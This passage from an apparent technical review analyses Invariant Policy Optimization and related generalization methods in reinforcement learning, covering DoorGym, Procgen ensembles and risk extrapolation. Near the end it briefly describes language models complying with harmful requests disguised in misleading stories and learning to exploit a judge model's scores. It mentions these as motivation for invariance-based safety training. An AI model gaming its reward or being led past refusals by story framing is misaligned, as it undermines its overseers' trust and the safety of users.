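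Sonar and colleagues present the hooking strategy as more robust, but their success rates give this only limited support. Suppose that at friction 1.5 every policy that used the outside of the hook had a success rate 20 points lower than one that used the inside. With three such policies among PPO's five and none among IPO's, the gap would be 12 points. The measured gap was 2.8 points, although the error is too large to rule out 12.

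The success criterion may also hide a real difference. At 0.2 radians, the outer edge of a door between 80 and 120 centimeters wide has moved only 16 to 24 centimeters, so an insecure grip may be enough. Urakami and colleagues also measure the average time to open a door, which can change much more than the success rate. When they moved a policy from simulation to a real robot, its success rate fell from 70% to 59%, while its average opening time rose from 4.7 to 16.3 seconds. Part of that increase may be due to the real robot's longer time limit, 20 seconds instead of about 10. Opening times, or success rates for a larger door angle, would better test whether the hooking strategy helps.

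### Whether friction leaves the best action unchanged

IPO's condition that optimal actions stay the same holds only roughly when hinge friction varies between doors, because a door with more friction needs more force and the robot cannot observe the friction. The robot can detect that its hook is moving slowly, but the same position and speed may require different torques on different doors.

DoorGym's standard reward adds to the problem. At every step, it increases with the door's angle (weighted by 30) and decreases with the force or torque the robot applies, the distance between the robot's fingertip and the handle, and the deviation from an ideal orientation for hooking the handle. More friction changes the balance between effort and door angle, so the optimal action can change too.

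The effect may be negligible for friction values of 0 and 0.1, and other properties of the doors probably matter more. By default, DoorGym varies the mass of the door from 22.4 to 76.5 kilograms, and a heavier door needs more force to start moving. If Sonar and colleagues kept this setting, the required force could vary more from level to level within one domain than its average differs between the two domains. There would then be hardly any difference between domains for the invariance constraint to use.

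At friction 1.1 to 1.5, where the policy has to generalize, the required force is larger, so the condition is least likely to hold. The policy may still open the door if it learned to grip the handle securely, because the robot can then keep pulling.

The reward also makes it unlikely that the two strategies differ as a causal feature differs from a spurious one, because its orientation term favors proper hooking in both training domains. If hooking earns more there, PPO's usual strategy is a suboptimal solution where training got stuck, and better optimization of the pooled return would fix it. If the two strategies earn the same, both are invariant. In either case, the invariance constraint gives no reason to prefer the inside of the hook beyond those ordinary training already provides.

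The unequal sizes of the two domains could explain some of the difference in behavior more simply, since IPO gives the doors with friction half of the weight instead of a quarter. A door with no friction may keep swinging after a push, so the robot can open it with a loose contact, and giving more weight to the doors with friction would encourage a firmer grip. Training PPO with equal weights for the two domains would show how much the weighting matters.

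IPO could also be compared with PPO trained on DoorGym's full range of doors. Urakami and colleagues trained one policy on a single door and another on randomized doors, both with a pull handle and a floating hook. The single-door policy opened 50% of randomized test doors, and the policy trained on randomized doors opened 95%. On the single door, they succeeded 92% and 99% of the time, so training on varied doors did not reduce success even there. Their test doors came from the same ranges as the training doors, which makes their test easier than one with friction of 1.1 or more. Still, a designer who can set the friction in a simulator can usually train on more friction values, and IPO would have to improve on PPO trained that way.

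### The missing control for averaging

IPO gives each domain its own network, averages the networks' outputs, trains the networks in turns and uses half the baseline's learning rate. Only the first of these changes uses the domain labels, and a comparison with plain PPO cannot isolate its effect.

The lower learning rate alone could matter. Because DoorGym's PPO uses Adam, each player changes its own weights about half as much as the baseline would, and its output makes up only half of the average. One turn therefore moves the averaged policy about a quarter as far as one PPO update. Slower changes could steer training toward a different solution or leave more of the random starting weights in place. (Sonar and colleagues also list an entropy bonus of 0.01, a small reward for random actions, where Urakami and colleagues list 0. But they used it for both methods, so it doesn't favor either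 directly.)

The most informative control would be IPO with randomly grouped levels. In the key task, each of the two groups would contain 12 levels with red keys and 12 with green. Everything else would stay as in IPO, including the two networks, the turns, the averaging and the learning rate. Together with a slower version of PPO, this gives four conditions, each of which differs from the one above it in fewer respects than IPO differs from PPO:

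| Condition | Networks | Grouping | Learning rate | Effect isolated by comparison with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | None | 0.001 | – |
| Slower PPO | 1 | None | 0.0005 | Learning rate |
| IPO with random groups | 2 | Random | 0.0005 | Averaging and taking turns |
| IPO | 2 | By color | 0.0005 | Domain labels |

If random groups also gave about 0.85 ± 0.03 on grey keys, the labels would contribute nothing measurable, and IPO's consistency would come from averaging or from slower training. One could then get the same benefit without sorting the levels. If random groups did as badly as PPO, the consistency would come from the labels. This part of the comparison might not need many seeds. If both versions of IPO had a standard deviation of 0.03, fewer than ten seeds per version would detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% probability.

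Even a clear advantage for grouping by color would not prove that invariance is the reason, because red has the code 0. When an input is zero, its weight gets no gradient, so the network for the red domain never adjusts its color weights in response to the key or the door, only in response to other objects such as the walls and the green goal. Half of the averaged policy would thus be less tuned to key color simply because of an arbitrary code. With random groups, both networks would learn from green keys and this effect would disappear. Training on green and blue keys instead of red and green would avoid the problem.

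In the door task, random grouping would also change how much each friction value counts. If one group had 24 random levels and the other 8, a quarter of each group would have a friction of 0.1 on average, so these levels would again have a quarter of the total weight instead of half. To isolate the effect of the labels, one would have to sample the levels with a friction of 0.1 three times as often as the others, in both the random groups and the pooled baseline.

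The key task needs only 120,000 steps per run, so these controls would take little compute. A brief search found no independent replication of either experiment and no later work that uses the released code on these two tasks. The rerun by Agarwal and colleagues covered only linear control.

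## Splitting the levels of pixel-based games: experiments with related methods

Procgen's levels don't have the domain labels that IPO needs. Sonar and colleagues did not test IPO on Procgen, so we can only work out what it would require and look at related methods that train several policies on subsets of levels.

### Turning 200 seeds into domains

Procgen's easy setting allows 200 training levels and 25 million steps of experience. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, used 16,384 steps for each update of their PPO baseline, which comes to 1,526 updates within that budget. In IPO, every player's turn needs new experience on its own levels, because the averaged policy changes after each turn. With the same batch size, the budget allows the following:

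| Grouping | Networks | Steps per player | Rounds of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without groups | 1 | 25 million | 1,526 |
| One domain per level | 200 | 125,000 | 7 |
| Four random groups of 50 levels | 4 | 6.25 million | 381 |
| Four groups by background | 4 | 6.25 million | 381 |

With one domain per level, the agent has to run 200 networks to choose each action, which adds up to five billion network evaluations over training. Ghosh and colleagues gave each network in their method a separate GPU and found more than four networks impractical. Seven rounds are also far too few. Cutting each turn to 82 steps would restore the number of rounds, but 82 steps on a single level give a very noisy estimate of which actions helped. The players could share all layers except the last, which would save most of the computation. The shared layers would then act as the representation $\Phi$ and need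 their own updates, as in Variable-Phi.

The 200 constraints would exclude very little, because the image on the screen often shows enough of the layout and background for a policy to recognize each level and follow a memorized route. If two levels look the same at first but require different actions, no policy without memory is optimal in both, and the game has no equilibrium. Every coincidence also looks useful when a domain has only one level. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* that every pattern appears relevant in a dataset of size 1.

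Random groups of levels are easy to make but don't differ systematically. This is less of a problem on Procgen, because a link that exists throughout the game also exists in the test levels, so a policy may as well use it. The harmful links are accidents of the 200 training levels. Suppose the background has nothing to do with the position of the exit, so that a blue background and an exit on the right go together in half of all levels. Among 200 training levels, the share will typically differ from 50% by 3.5 percentage points, and the shares in two random groups of 50 levels will typically differ from each other by 10 points. Accidental links therefore do vary between groups, but IPO's constraint still doesn't exclude a network that has memorized all 200 levels.

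Grouping levels by a visible trait comes closest to IPO's own experiments. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) notes, for example, that background images differ between levels of Jumper and that the colors of the characters vary in BigFish. The designer has to know that the trait is irrelevant and extract it from the program that generates the levels. As with key color, the network can see the trait and satisfy the constraint by treating each background separately. Procgen's usual test would also do little to reward a policy for ignoring the background, because it uses the same backgrounds as training. A fairer test of IPO would reserve some backgrounds for testing.

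Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe the choice of domains as circular, because one needs suitable domains to find out which correlations are spurious but has to know this already to define them. Their method creates domains by transforming the data, for instance by rotating images, and learns during training how often to use each transformation. They tested it on image classifiers. The method doesn't need fixed groups, but somebody still has to choose the kinds of transformation. In Procgen, one could safely change colors and backgrounds, but not move the walls of a maze, because that would change the best route.

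### Ten policies in CoinRun

In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran et al. (2020) tested the method most similar to IPO on CoinRun, a pixel-based game in which a character runs and jumps through a side-scrolling level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin at the end. They trained on 500 levels for 256 million frames and split the levels into ten subsets, or 50 levels each if the subsets are equal.

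Their method, instance-agnostic policy ensembles, has one policy per subset of levels. All ten policies share a large network with memory, and each adds a single layer of its own, so ten policies take little more computation than one. The agent acts on the average of their probabilities, both in training and on new levels. Each policy learns from the episodes on its own subset, while the shared network learns from all of them. Because the actions are drawn from the average, the algorithm has to reweight the data by how likely each policy was to choose those actions.

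| Method | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 ± 0.09 | 7.47 ± 0.25 |
| Penalty on large weights | 9.56 ± 0.14 | 7.49 ± 0.22 |
| Weight penalty and masked image patches | 9.36 ± 0.15 | 7.99 ± 0.20 |
| Policy ensemble with weight penalty | 9.54 ± 0.13 | 8.23 ± 0.18 |
| Training on unlimited levels | 9.14 ± 0.14 | 9.05 ± 0.23 |

The fairest comparison is with the agent that uses only the weight penalty, since the ensemble uses the same penalty. The ensemble closes nearly half the gap between that agent and one trained on unlimited levels. Its lead over masking image patches is only 0.24, about the size of the stated uncertainties. The baseline is an actor-critic algorithm that learns from reweighted data, not PPO, so the experiment doesn't show how the ensemble compares with PPO.

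Acting on the average during training helped. When each policy instead collected its own experience on its subset, the method did worse on new levels, and the ten policies differed more from one another.

Bertran and colleagues justify the average as a way to counter what they call speed-running. An agent that has memorized a level can take a running jump because it remembers that the landing spot is safe, but the same jump may be fatal on a new level. Consistent with this, on training levels that both solved, the agent trained on unlimited levels took an average of 4.65 frames longer than the baseline to reach the coin, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames. The average over subsets discourages such jumps because the other nine policies gain no advantage from a jump that is safe only on one remembered level.

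They also prove that a policy that generalizes across levels may be suboptimal on a finite set of training levels. Their example is a game of chance with several buttons. Suppose there are ten, and button 0 gives a point 60% of the time while each of the others gives one 30% of the time. In a fixed level, the outcome of every press is settled in advance, so an agent with memory can learn which buttons will give a point at each step. At least one button does so on about 98% of steps, so the agent earns about 0.98 points per step. On a new level, the memorized sequence earns only about 0.36 points per step, while always pressing button 0 earns 0.6 on average on any level.

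This is a problem for IPO because its constraint, applied to the training levels, rejects the policy of always pressing button 0, since a memorized sequence does better there. Likewise, in CoinRun, the agent trained on unlimited levels scored highest of the five agents on new levels and lowest on the 500 training levels. The general policy would be optimal if IPO could average the return over all possible levels, but no training procedure can measure that average from a few hundred levels.

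The formal argument for the ensemble is a bound on the difference between a policy's values on the training levels $I$ and on the full game:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|V^I-V\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\,\mathrm{MI}}.$$

$C$ is the range of possible values, $|I|$ is the number of training levels, and $\mathrm{MI}$ is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, roughly how much the policy reveals about which levels it was trained on. If the mutual information stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. IPO has no comparable term, since nothing in its objective limits what a policy can store about individual levels.

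Another difference is that Bertran and colleagues assume every subset is a representative sample of the game, so that each policy could generalize by itself, while IPO needs domains that differ. In the ensemble, each policy also maximizes its own return instead of the return of the average.

### LEEP: what to do on an unfamiliar level

Ghosh and colleagues view the problem differently, and illustrate it with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. It can learn the map of every training zoo perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to read maps. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been better.

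In their formal version, limited training leaves the agent uncertain about which of many possible games it is playing. They call this an epistemic POMDP, a decision process whose hidden part is the agent's own uncertainty. The best policy for this process may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible game.

A guessing task shows how overconfidence can hurt an agent. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing one point for each wrong guess. It learns to identify the training pictures on the first guess. Suppose a new picture has a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses 2 points on average, because 10% of the time it is wrong 20 times in a row. An agent that switches to "coat" after one wrong guess loses only 0.1 on average. The best strategy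 without memory is to guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, which loses about 0.6 on average.

A robot that always peeks violates IPO's constraint. A robot that reads familiar maps and peeks when a map is unfamiliar satisfies it, but so does a robot that confidently misreads every new map.

To approximate the best policy under this uncertainty, Ghosh and colleagues proposed *linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP* (LEEP). LEEP uses PPO to train four policies, each on levels drawn at random with replacement from the 200 training levels. With 200 draws, a policy gets about 127 different levels, and the policies' sets overlap. Each policy collects its own experience, and LEEP penalizes it for deviating from the combined policy at each state it visits. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any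 of the four policies assigns to it, then rescales these values to sum to 1.

This rule handles disagreement between policies differently from IPO's. Suppose three policies give "left" a score of 4 and "right" a score of 0, and the fourth has the scores reversed. Averaging scores, as IPO does, gives "left" a probability of 0.88, and averaging probabilities gives 0.74. LEEP's rule gives 0.5, so the agent tries both directions, which may free it if it is stuck in front of a wall. In Maze, LEEP did worse on test levels with averaged probabilities than with its usual maximum. This is a reason to expect IPO's rule to do worse still, though nobody seems to have tried it in this setting.

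Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, with five seeds and up to 50 million steps. On new levels it beat PPO in every game except BigFish, where it matched PPO, and its results varied less between seeds. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

Their paper shows these results as curves, but Zisselman and colleagues give scores for all 16 games after 25 million steps, averaged over ten runs. These are six of them:

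| Game | PPO, training | LEEP, training | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 5.3 | 24.9 | 3.2 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

LEEP had a higher average than PPO on new levels only in Maze, Heist and BigFish. In StarPilot and Miner, generalization wasn't the main problem, because LEEP barely learned the training levels. This is probably because its four policies split the training steps, leaving each with 6.25 million. IPO with four groups would have to divide its experience in the same way.

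### What the ensembles imply for IPO

LEEP's ideal objective has the same weakness as IPO's constraint. With resampled levels, the expected return in the approximate epistemic POMDP is the average return over the four samples. Maximizing this average is pooled training with some levels counted more often than others, and a policy that has memorized every level achieves the maximum. If all four policies were copies of that policy, the penalty for disagreement would be zero.

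The benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds. Any level in one policy's sample has a 37% chance of being absent from another's. When a policy memorizes an action for that level, a policy that never trained on it is unlikely to choose the same action, and the penalty pushes the first policy toward actions the others would also choose. This pressure comes from differences in which levels the policies have seen, so it requires no factor that separates the groups. Most of it disappears without the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues found that an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO in Maze but did worse than LEEP.

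The two ensembles are therefore weak evidence for IPO. They show that training several policies on subsets of levels can improve generalization in some pixel-based games, which makes it plausible that IPO with random groups would help a little, so a test of IPO on Procgen would need the same random-group control as the key task. IPO also lacks the separately trained policies of both ensembles and the disagreement penalty of one. Small differences between such methods can matter a lot. Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with Distral, a similarly structured method for learning several tasks at once, and found that Distral learned the training levels faster but did not generalize as well.

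### Keeping only the changes on which levels agree

Parascandolo and colleagues found a way to use many domains with less computation. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all domains, so a weight changes even if only a few domains benefit. Their *AND-mask* compares the signs of the gradients and leaves a weight unchanged unless enough domains agree on the direction. With 64 domains and a threshold of 0.5, at least 48 have to agree. If the signs were random, that many would agree less than once in 10,000 cases.

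The mask has an effect similar to the canceling of opposite steps that probably gave IPO its advantage in linear control. It needs only one network, without IPO's game, which makes it practical to treat each level as a separate domain. It also changes the path of training instead of restricting the final solution, so it can help even where a memorizing policy would satisfy every constraint.

They showed this on an artificial classification task. Each input contained a complicated spiral pattern that was the same in all domains and an easy shortcut that differed between them. A simple linear rule based on the shortcuts classified the pooled training data perfectly, so a model could reach low training error without learning the spirals. Only the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy on new data, and IRM was among the methods that failed.

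For CoinRun, they first trained an expert with PPO for 400 million steps on the full range of levels. They recorded 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels and trained a second network to imitate the expert's action probabilities. The levels served as domains, but each training step used data from only one randomly chosen level, and the mask let through only gradients that stayed consistent over successive steps, and so across levels. On 2,000 test levels, the imitation error was lower with the mask than with ordinary Adam, after 1,024 trials per method to find good settings.

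This supports the idea that comparing single levels can reveal what they have in common, but the evidence is indirect for reinforcement learning. Imitation is supervised learning, which Parascandolo and colleagues chose because it is simpler. They report the lowest test error of the ten best runs, so the results are somewhat optimistic for both methods. A smaller imitation error also does not necessarily mean more coins. In reinforcement learning the gradients are much noisier, and a strict mask might block useful changes along with the accidental ones.

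### Mazes, keys and exploration

Zisselman and colleagues argue that some Procgen games need more than invariance. They list IPO among invariance methods but did not run it. Their thought experiment removes the walls and the goal from the image of a maze. Every maze then looks the same, so the input is as invariant as it can be. An agent with memory can still solve the training mazes by bumping into walls until it recognizes which maze it is in and then following the memorized route. When they tried this with 128 training mazes, the agent solved 85% of them, but on new mazes it did about as well as a random policy.

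The difficulty is that the right route depends on the particular maze. In BigFish, a policy loses nothing by ignoring the color of the characters. In Maze and Heist, a policy has to use the positions of walls or keys, which also identify the level. The network can use these positions to memorize levels, but removing them would make the task unsolvable without memory.

This argument is slightly weaker against IPO than it sounds, because IPO doesn't require all levels to look the same. A rule that finds the shortest path through any maze is optimal in every group of mazes, so an invariant policy exists. But a list of memorized routes is equally optimal on the training mazes.

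Their own method, *ExpGen*, relies on exploration being harder to memorize. One policy learns to visit as many different states as possible. Its reward increases with the distance between the current image and the most similar ones from earlier in the episode. In Maze with 200 training levels, this policy's score was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 38.8% lower for a policy trained on the game's own reward. ExpGen also trains ten ordinary policies to maximize the game's reward. If enough of them agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it explores for a random number of steps before checking again for agreement. The algorithm doesn't assign different levels to the ten policies, so they can disagree purely because of chance differences in training.

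| Game, new levels | PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

IDAAC, the strongest invariance-based baseline, uses an adversarial loss to discourage reliance on spurious features. It does no better than PPO in Maze, and its score of 3.5 in Heist is close to the 3.15 that Keshari measured in 2026 for random play on unseen levels, though in a separate experiment. ExpGen with PPO roughly doubles IDAAC's score in Heist. It also has a higher average score than LEEP in every game except Leaper (4.0 against 4.4), which suggests that deliberate exploration works better than the random choices LEEP makes when its policies disagree. *How Ensembles of Distilled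 Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also studies ensembles, whose policies learn by imitating one that is already trained.

In BigFish and Plunder the order is reversed, and IDAAC is far ahead. Its lead may not come from invariance alone, because IDAAC also trains the policy separately from the network that estimates future rewards. The two approaches combine well. When ExpGen uses IDAAC in place of PPO, it keeps the high scores in BigFish and Plunder and most of the gains in Maze and Heist, and it is at most 0.4 points below IDAAC alone in any game. Dodgeball remains hard for all of these methods. The best score on its new levels is 4.2, from UCB-DrAC, which trains the policy to act the same way on altered versions of an image.

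## How later research has used the method

Few researchers seem to have used IPO since its publication. Seven searches, four in a preprint archive and three on the wider web, found no paper that builds on the method, no reliable citation count and no IPO result on Procgen. None of the searches named Procgen, so they could have missed such a result.

At least three papers cite the method, but only one includes experiments with it. Agarwal and colleagues used it as a baseline on linear control, where it did about as badly in new domains as a policy that never acts. Saengkyongam and colleagues mention it as earlier work. Zisselman and colleagues cite it twice in lists of methods for finding invariance, but leave it out of their Procgen comparison.

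### Tasks on which IPO could have run

Agarwal and colleagues also tested their own method on two tasks with pixel observations, without IPO as a baseline. In the first, a block moves toward an obstacle and has to jump at exactly the right distance. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights, which makes 286 versions of the task. The agent trains on 18 of them and has to solve the other 268. These are the percentages it solved, averaged over 100 runs:

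| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The columns differ in the choice of training versions. Most test versions lie between the training versions in the wide grid and beyond them in the narrow grid. In the random grid, the training versions are a random sample. Random convolution is a form of data augmentation that passes each image through a randomly drawn filter, which changes its colors and textures.

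IPO would have suited this task fairly well. The height of the floor doesn't affect when the agent should jump, so one could group the training versions by height, as Sonar and colleagues grouped levels by key color.

The second task comes from the Distracting Control Suite, in which a video plays behind a simulated robot. Agarwal and colleagues trained on two videos, each of which could have been treated as a domain, and tested on 30 new ones.

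IPO would have needed some adaptation for both tasks. In the jumping task, the agents learned by imitating optimal runs, but IPO's game between domains was originally a method for supervised learning, which includes imitation. In the robot task, they learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. IPO uses PPO, but PPO is not essential to it.

Procgen differs in that its levels don't come in groups. Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks that rely entirely on procedural generation limit how precisely researchers can study generalization. They recommend combining generated levels with factors that the researcher can control. The Distracting Control Suite has such factors, including object colors and camera angle, and any of them could define domains for IPO.

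### Invariant models and equal returns

Two other approaches from 2020 share IPO's aim but require different things to stay the same across domains.

| Method | What should stay the same | What has to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | The best way to act on the features | One policy per domain |
| Invariant causal prediction for block MDPs | How states change and produce rewards | Models of the dynamics and reward, then a policy |
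| Risk extrapolation | The average return | One policy |

A *block MDP* is a decision process in which each hidden state can produce many different observations, but each observation comes from only one state. The right function could therefore recover the state from an observation. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues proposed a way to look for such a function in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020). As Sonar and colleagues describe it, the method uses IRM to find a smaller decision process that is *bisimilar* to the full one, merging two states only if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. The method learns models of the full dynamics, the causal part and the rewards, along with a mapping between the first two. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy.

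In the key task, the smaller process would keep the positions and types of objects and drop their colors. It would also have to predict what happens after every action, including useless ones. IPO only has to find the best action, which Sonar and colleagues argue could make its problem much simpler. But a model of the dynamics can learn from every step even when the robot never reaches the goal, while IPO gets almost no useful signal in that case.

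The jumping task offers some support for focusing on actions instead of rewards. The right moment to jump depends only on the distance to the obstacle, but the expected return also depends on where the obstacle stands. A bisimulation metric, which compares situations by their rewards, therefore separates situations that call for the same action. Random convolution alone solved 71.3% of versions in the random grid. Adding the bisimulation metric reduced this to 33.4%, while adding policy similarity, which compares actions, raised it to 83.4%. The experiment used a different bisimulation method from the one Zhang, Lyle and colleagues proposed, so it is only indirect evidence about their approach.

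Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs neither models nor extra policies. Its aim is a predictor that does well on *affine combinations* of the training domains. The weights in such a combination add up to 1 but can be negative, for example 1.5 and −0.5, so it can reach beyond any mixture of the domains. If the returns in all domains are equal, every affine combination has that same return. The practical version, V-REx, therefore penalizes differences between domains. Written for returns, its objective is

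$$\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{d=1}^{n_d}R^d(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_d\big[R^d(\pi)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sonar and colleagues report that risk extrapolation improved the performance of reinforcement learning agents whose observations included noisy copies of the true state.

In the key task, however, PPO already does equally well with red and green keys, so there is almost no variance to penalize. The penalty could still change the course of training, but it wouldn't rule out a policy that does worse with grey keys.

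Equal returns can also be the wrong goal. Suppose the best possible return is 10 on doors without friction and 6 on doors with friction. For two domains, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their returns. Lowering the higher return by a small $\delta$ reduces the average by $\delta/2$, but it also reduces the penalty by about $\lambda\cdot 4\cdot\delta/2$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.25, a policy can score higher on the objective by doing worse on the doors without friction, even if it does no better on the doors with friction. IPO avoids this problem because each player maximizes only the return in its own domain.

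### Learned invariance in a large comparison

Much of the later work on ignoring distractions uses *behavioral metrics*, which assign a small distance to two observations if they lead to similar rewards and next states. Computing this distance doesn't require domain labels, because any two observations can be compared.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these methods, but not IPO, on 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with pixels, in 370 configurations of task and noise. In its setting, the hidden state has a part that matters for the task and a noise part that changes independently of the agent's actions and never affects the reward. Key color and the distractor matrix in linear control roughly fit this description of noise, but hinge friction does not, because it changes how the door moves.

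The two baselines, DeepMDP and SAC without any method for filtering noise, were surprisingly strong. DeepMDP adds two losses that train the representation to predict the reward and the next representation. The SimSR method did best with numerical observations, but Luo and colleagues traced this largely to its loss for predicting the next representation and its feature normalization. Layer normalization, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values, tended to improve all the methods.

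They also trained the representation with the metric loss alone, to isolate its effect, and measured how well the representation filtered out noise. An explicit metric loss brought only a marginal benefit in this test.

These results mean that a method like IPO needs stronger evidence that it helps, though they don't show that invariance is useless. Some common distractions, such as grayscale background videos, made the tasks only slightly harder, which leaves little room for improvement. Randomly projected observations and pixel noise remained difficult and would make better tests. The study also shows how easy it is to credit the wrong component. SimSR's success came largely from parts other than its metric, and IPO's advantage in linear control similarly probably came from how Adam rescales the gradients.

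### Imitation and language models

Later research has used the principle behind IPO more than its algorithm. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) extends IRM to agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. It replaces the prediction error in the IRM objective with an imitation error, such as the difference between how often the expert and the agent visit each situation. Like IPO, it seeks one policy that is optimal across domains, but the agent doesn't need a reward.

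*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) relies on being able to compute the IRMv1 penalty without specifying domains. This would remove the need for domain labels, but it also loses most of their benefit, because on a single pooled dataset the penalty cannot measure whether a feature is more reliable in one domain than in another.

In reinforcement learning for language models, the closest match is *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which starts explicitly from IRM and V-REx. A model may refuse a harmful request when it is phrased plainly but comply when the same request is put inside a misleading story. Wang and colleagues treat the different phrasings as domains and want the model's behavior to depend only on the intent.

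The rewards in these domains are not equally reliable. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but judging a free-form answer usually takes another model, whose score the trained model may learn to exploit. With a V-REx penalty, training can close the gap by making the multiple-choice answers worse, as in the door example. Wang and colleagues therefore use the multiple-choice version as an anchor $a$ and penalize only the other versions:

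$$\Omega=\sum_{c\neq a}\big(R_c-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

Here $R_c$ is the negative average reward for version $c$. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the anchor's value as a constant, so this term cannot reduce the gap by worsening performance on the anchor.

If the average reward is 0.9 on the anchor and 0.5 on the free-form version, the extra term makes rewarded free-form answers more likely, with a weight proportional to the difference, 0.4. If the free-form average rises to 0.95, the weight becomes negative and the term makes those answers less likely, on the assumption that the judge scores them too high. This assumption can be wrong, since the free-form version may be easier or use a different scale.

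Wang and colleagues report that, in tests covering safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, accuracy rose by 12.71% on groups of related prompts like those in training, and consistency rose by 33.49% on new kinds of prompts. Their method trains one policy, without IPO's game. The game would not fix unreliable rewards, because the player for the free-form domain would still be trained to maximize the judge's score.

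*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies a related idea to supervised training. A large language model rewrites each reasoning problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logical structure. The four versions act as domains, and a mask reduces updates to weights whose gradients vary widely between them. The mask is a gradual version of the AND-mask of Parascandolo and colleagues. The method raised accuracy by up to 14.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning but doubled the training time per pass over the data.

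### Why so few researchers use IPO

Missing domain labels are enough to explain why nobody seems to have tried IPO on Procgen. Procgen's lack of groups is documented, and other work has faced the same problem. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) notes that finding spurious correlations usually requires domain knowledge, although clustering can sometimes reveal them. Cheng and colleagues had to generate their own groups because reasoning problems don't come sorted by logical structure. But missing labels cannot explain IPO's absence from the jumping task and the Distracting Control Suite, where floor height and background video provide natural groups.

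Similarly, IPO would need too much computation to treat each Procgen level as a domain, but with two background videos it would only double the number of networks. Agarwal and colleagues accepted a comparable amount of computation for their own method, which used policies that had already trained for 500,000 steps. The explanation that computation discouraged researchers from using IPO on small numbers of domains is therefore an inference, and not a very convincing one.

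The method did badly in the only independent comparison, but no documentation shows whether this influenced other researchers. The comparison is limited evidence against the method, but researchers with many possible baselines have little reason to choose one that did so badly.

Outside Procgen, researchers most plausibly chose data augmentation over IPO because it is easier to use and works well, though this is an inference. Augmentation needs only one policy and no grouping of the training data. In the jumping task, random convolution solved 71.3% of the test versions in the random grid, against 9.3% for dropout and a weight penalty. Sonar and colleagues consider augmentation complementary to IPO because it could generate more domains. But once augmentation has removed most of a policy's dependence on color or background, IPO has less left to improve.

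Augmentation has a weakness that IPO might avoid. Agarwal and colleagues changed the jumping task so that the agent had to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Random convolution then made generalization worse, because it taught the agent to ignore color. With the levels grouped by floor height, IPO's objective would favor keeping color, since the best action depends on it in every domain. The search found no test of IPO on such a task.
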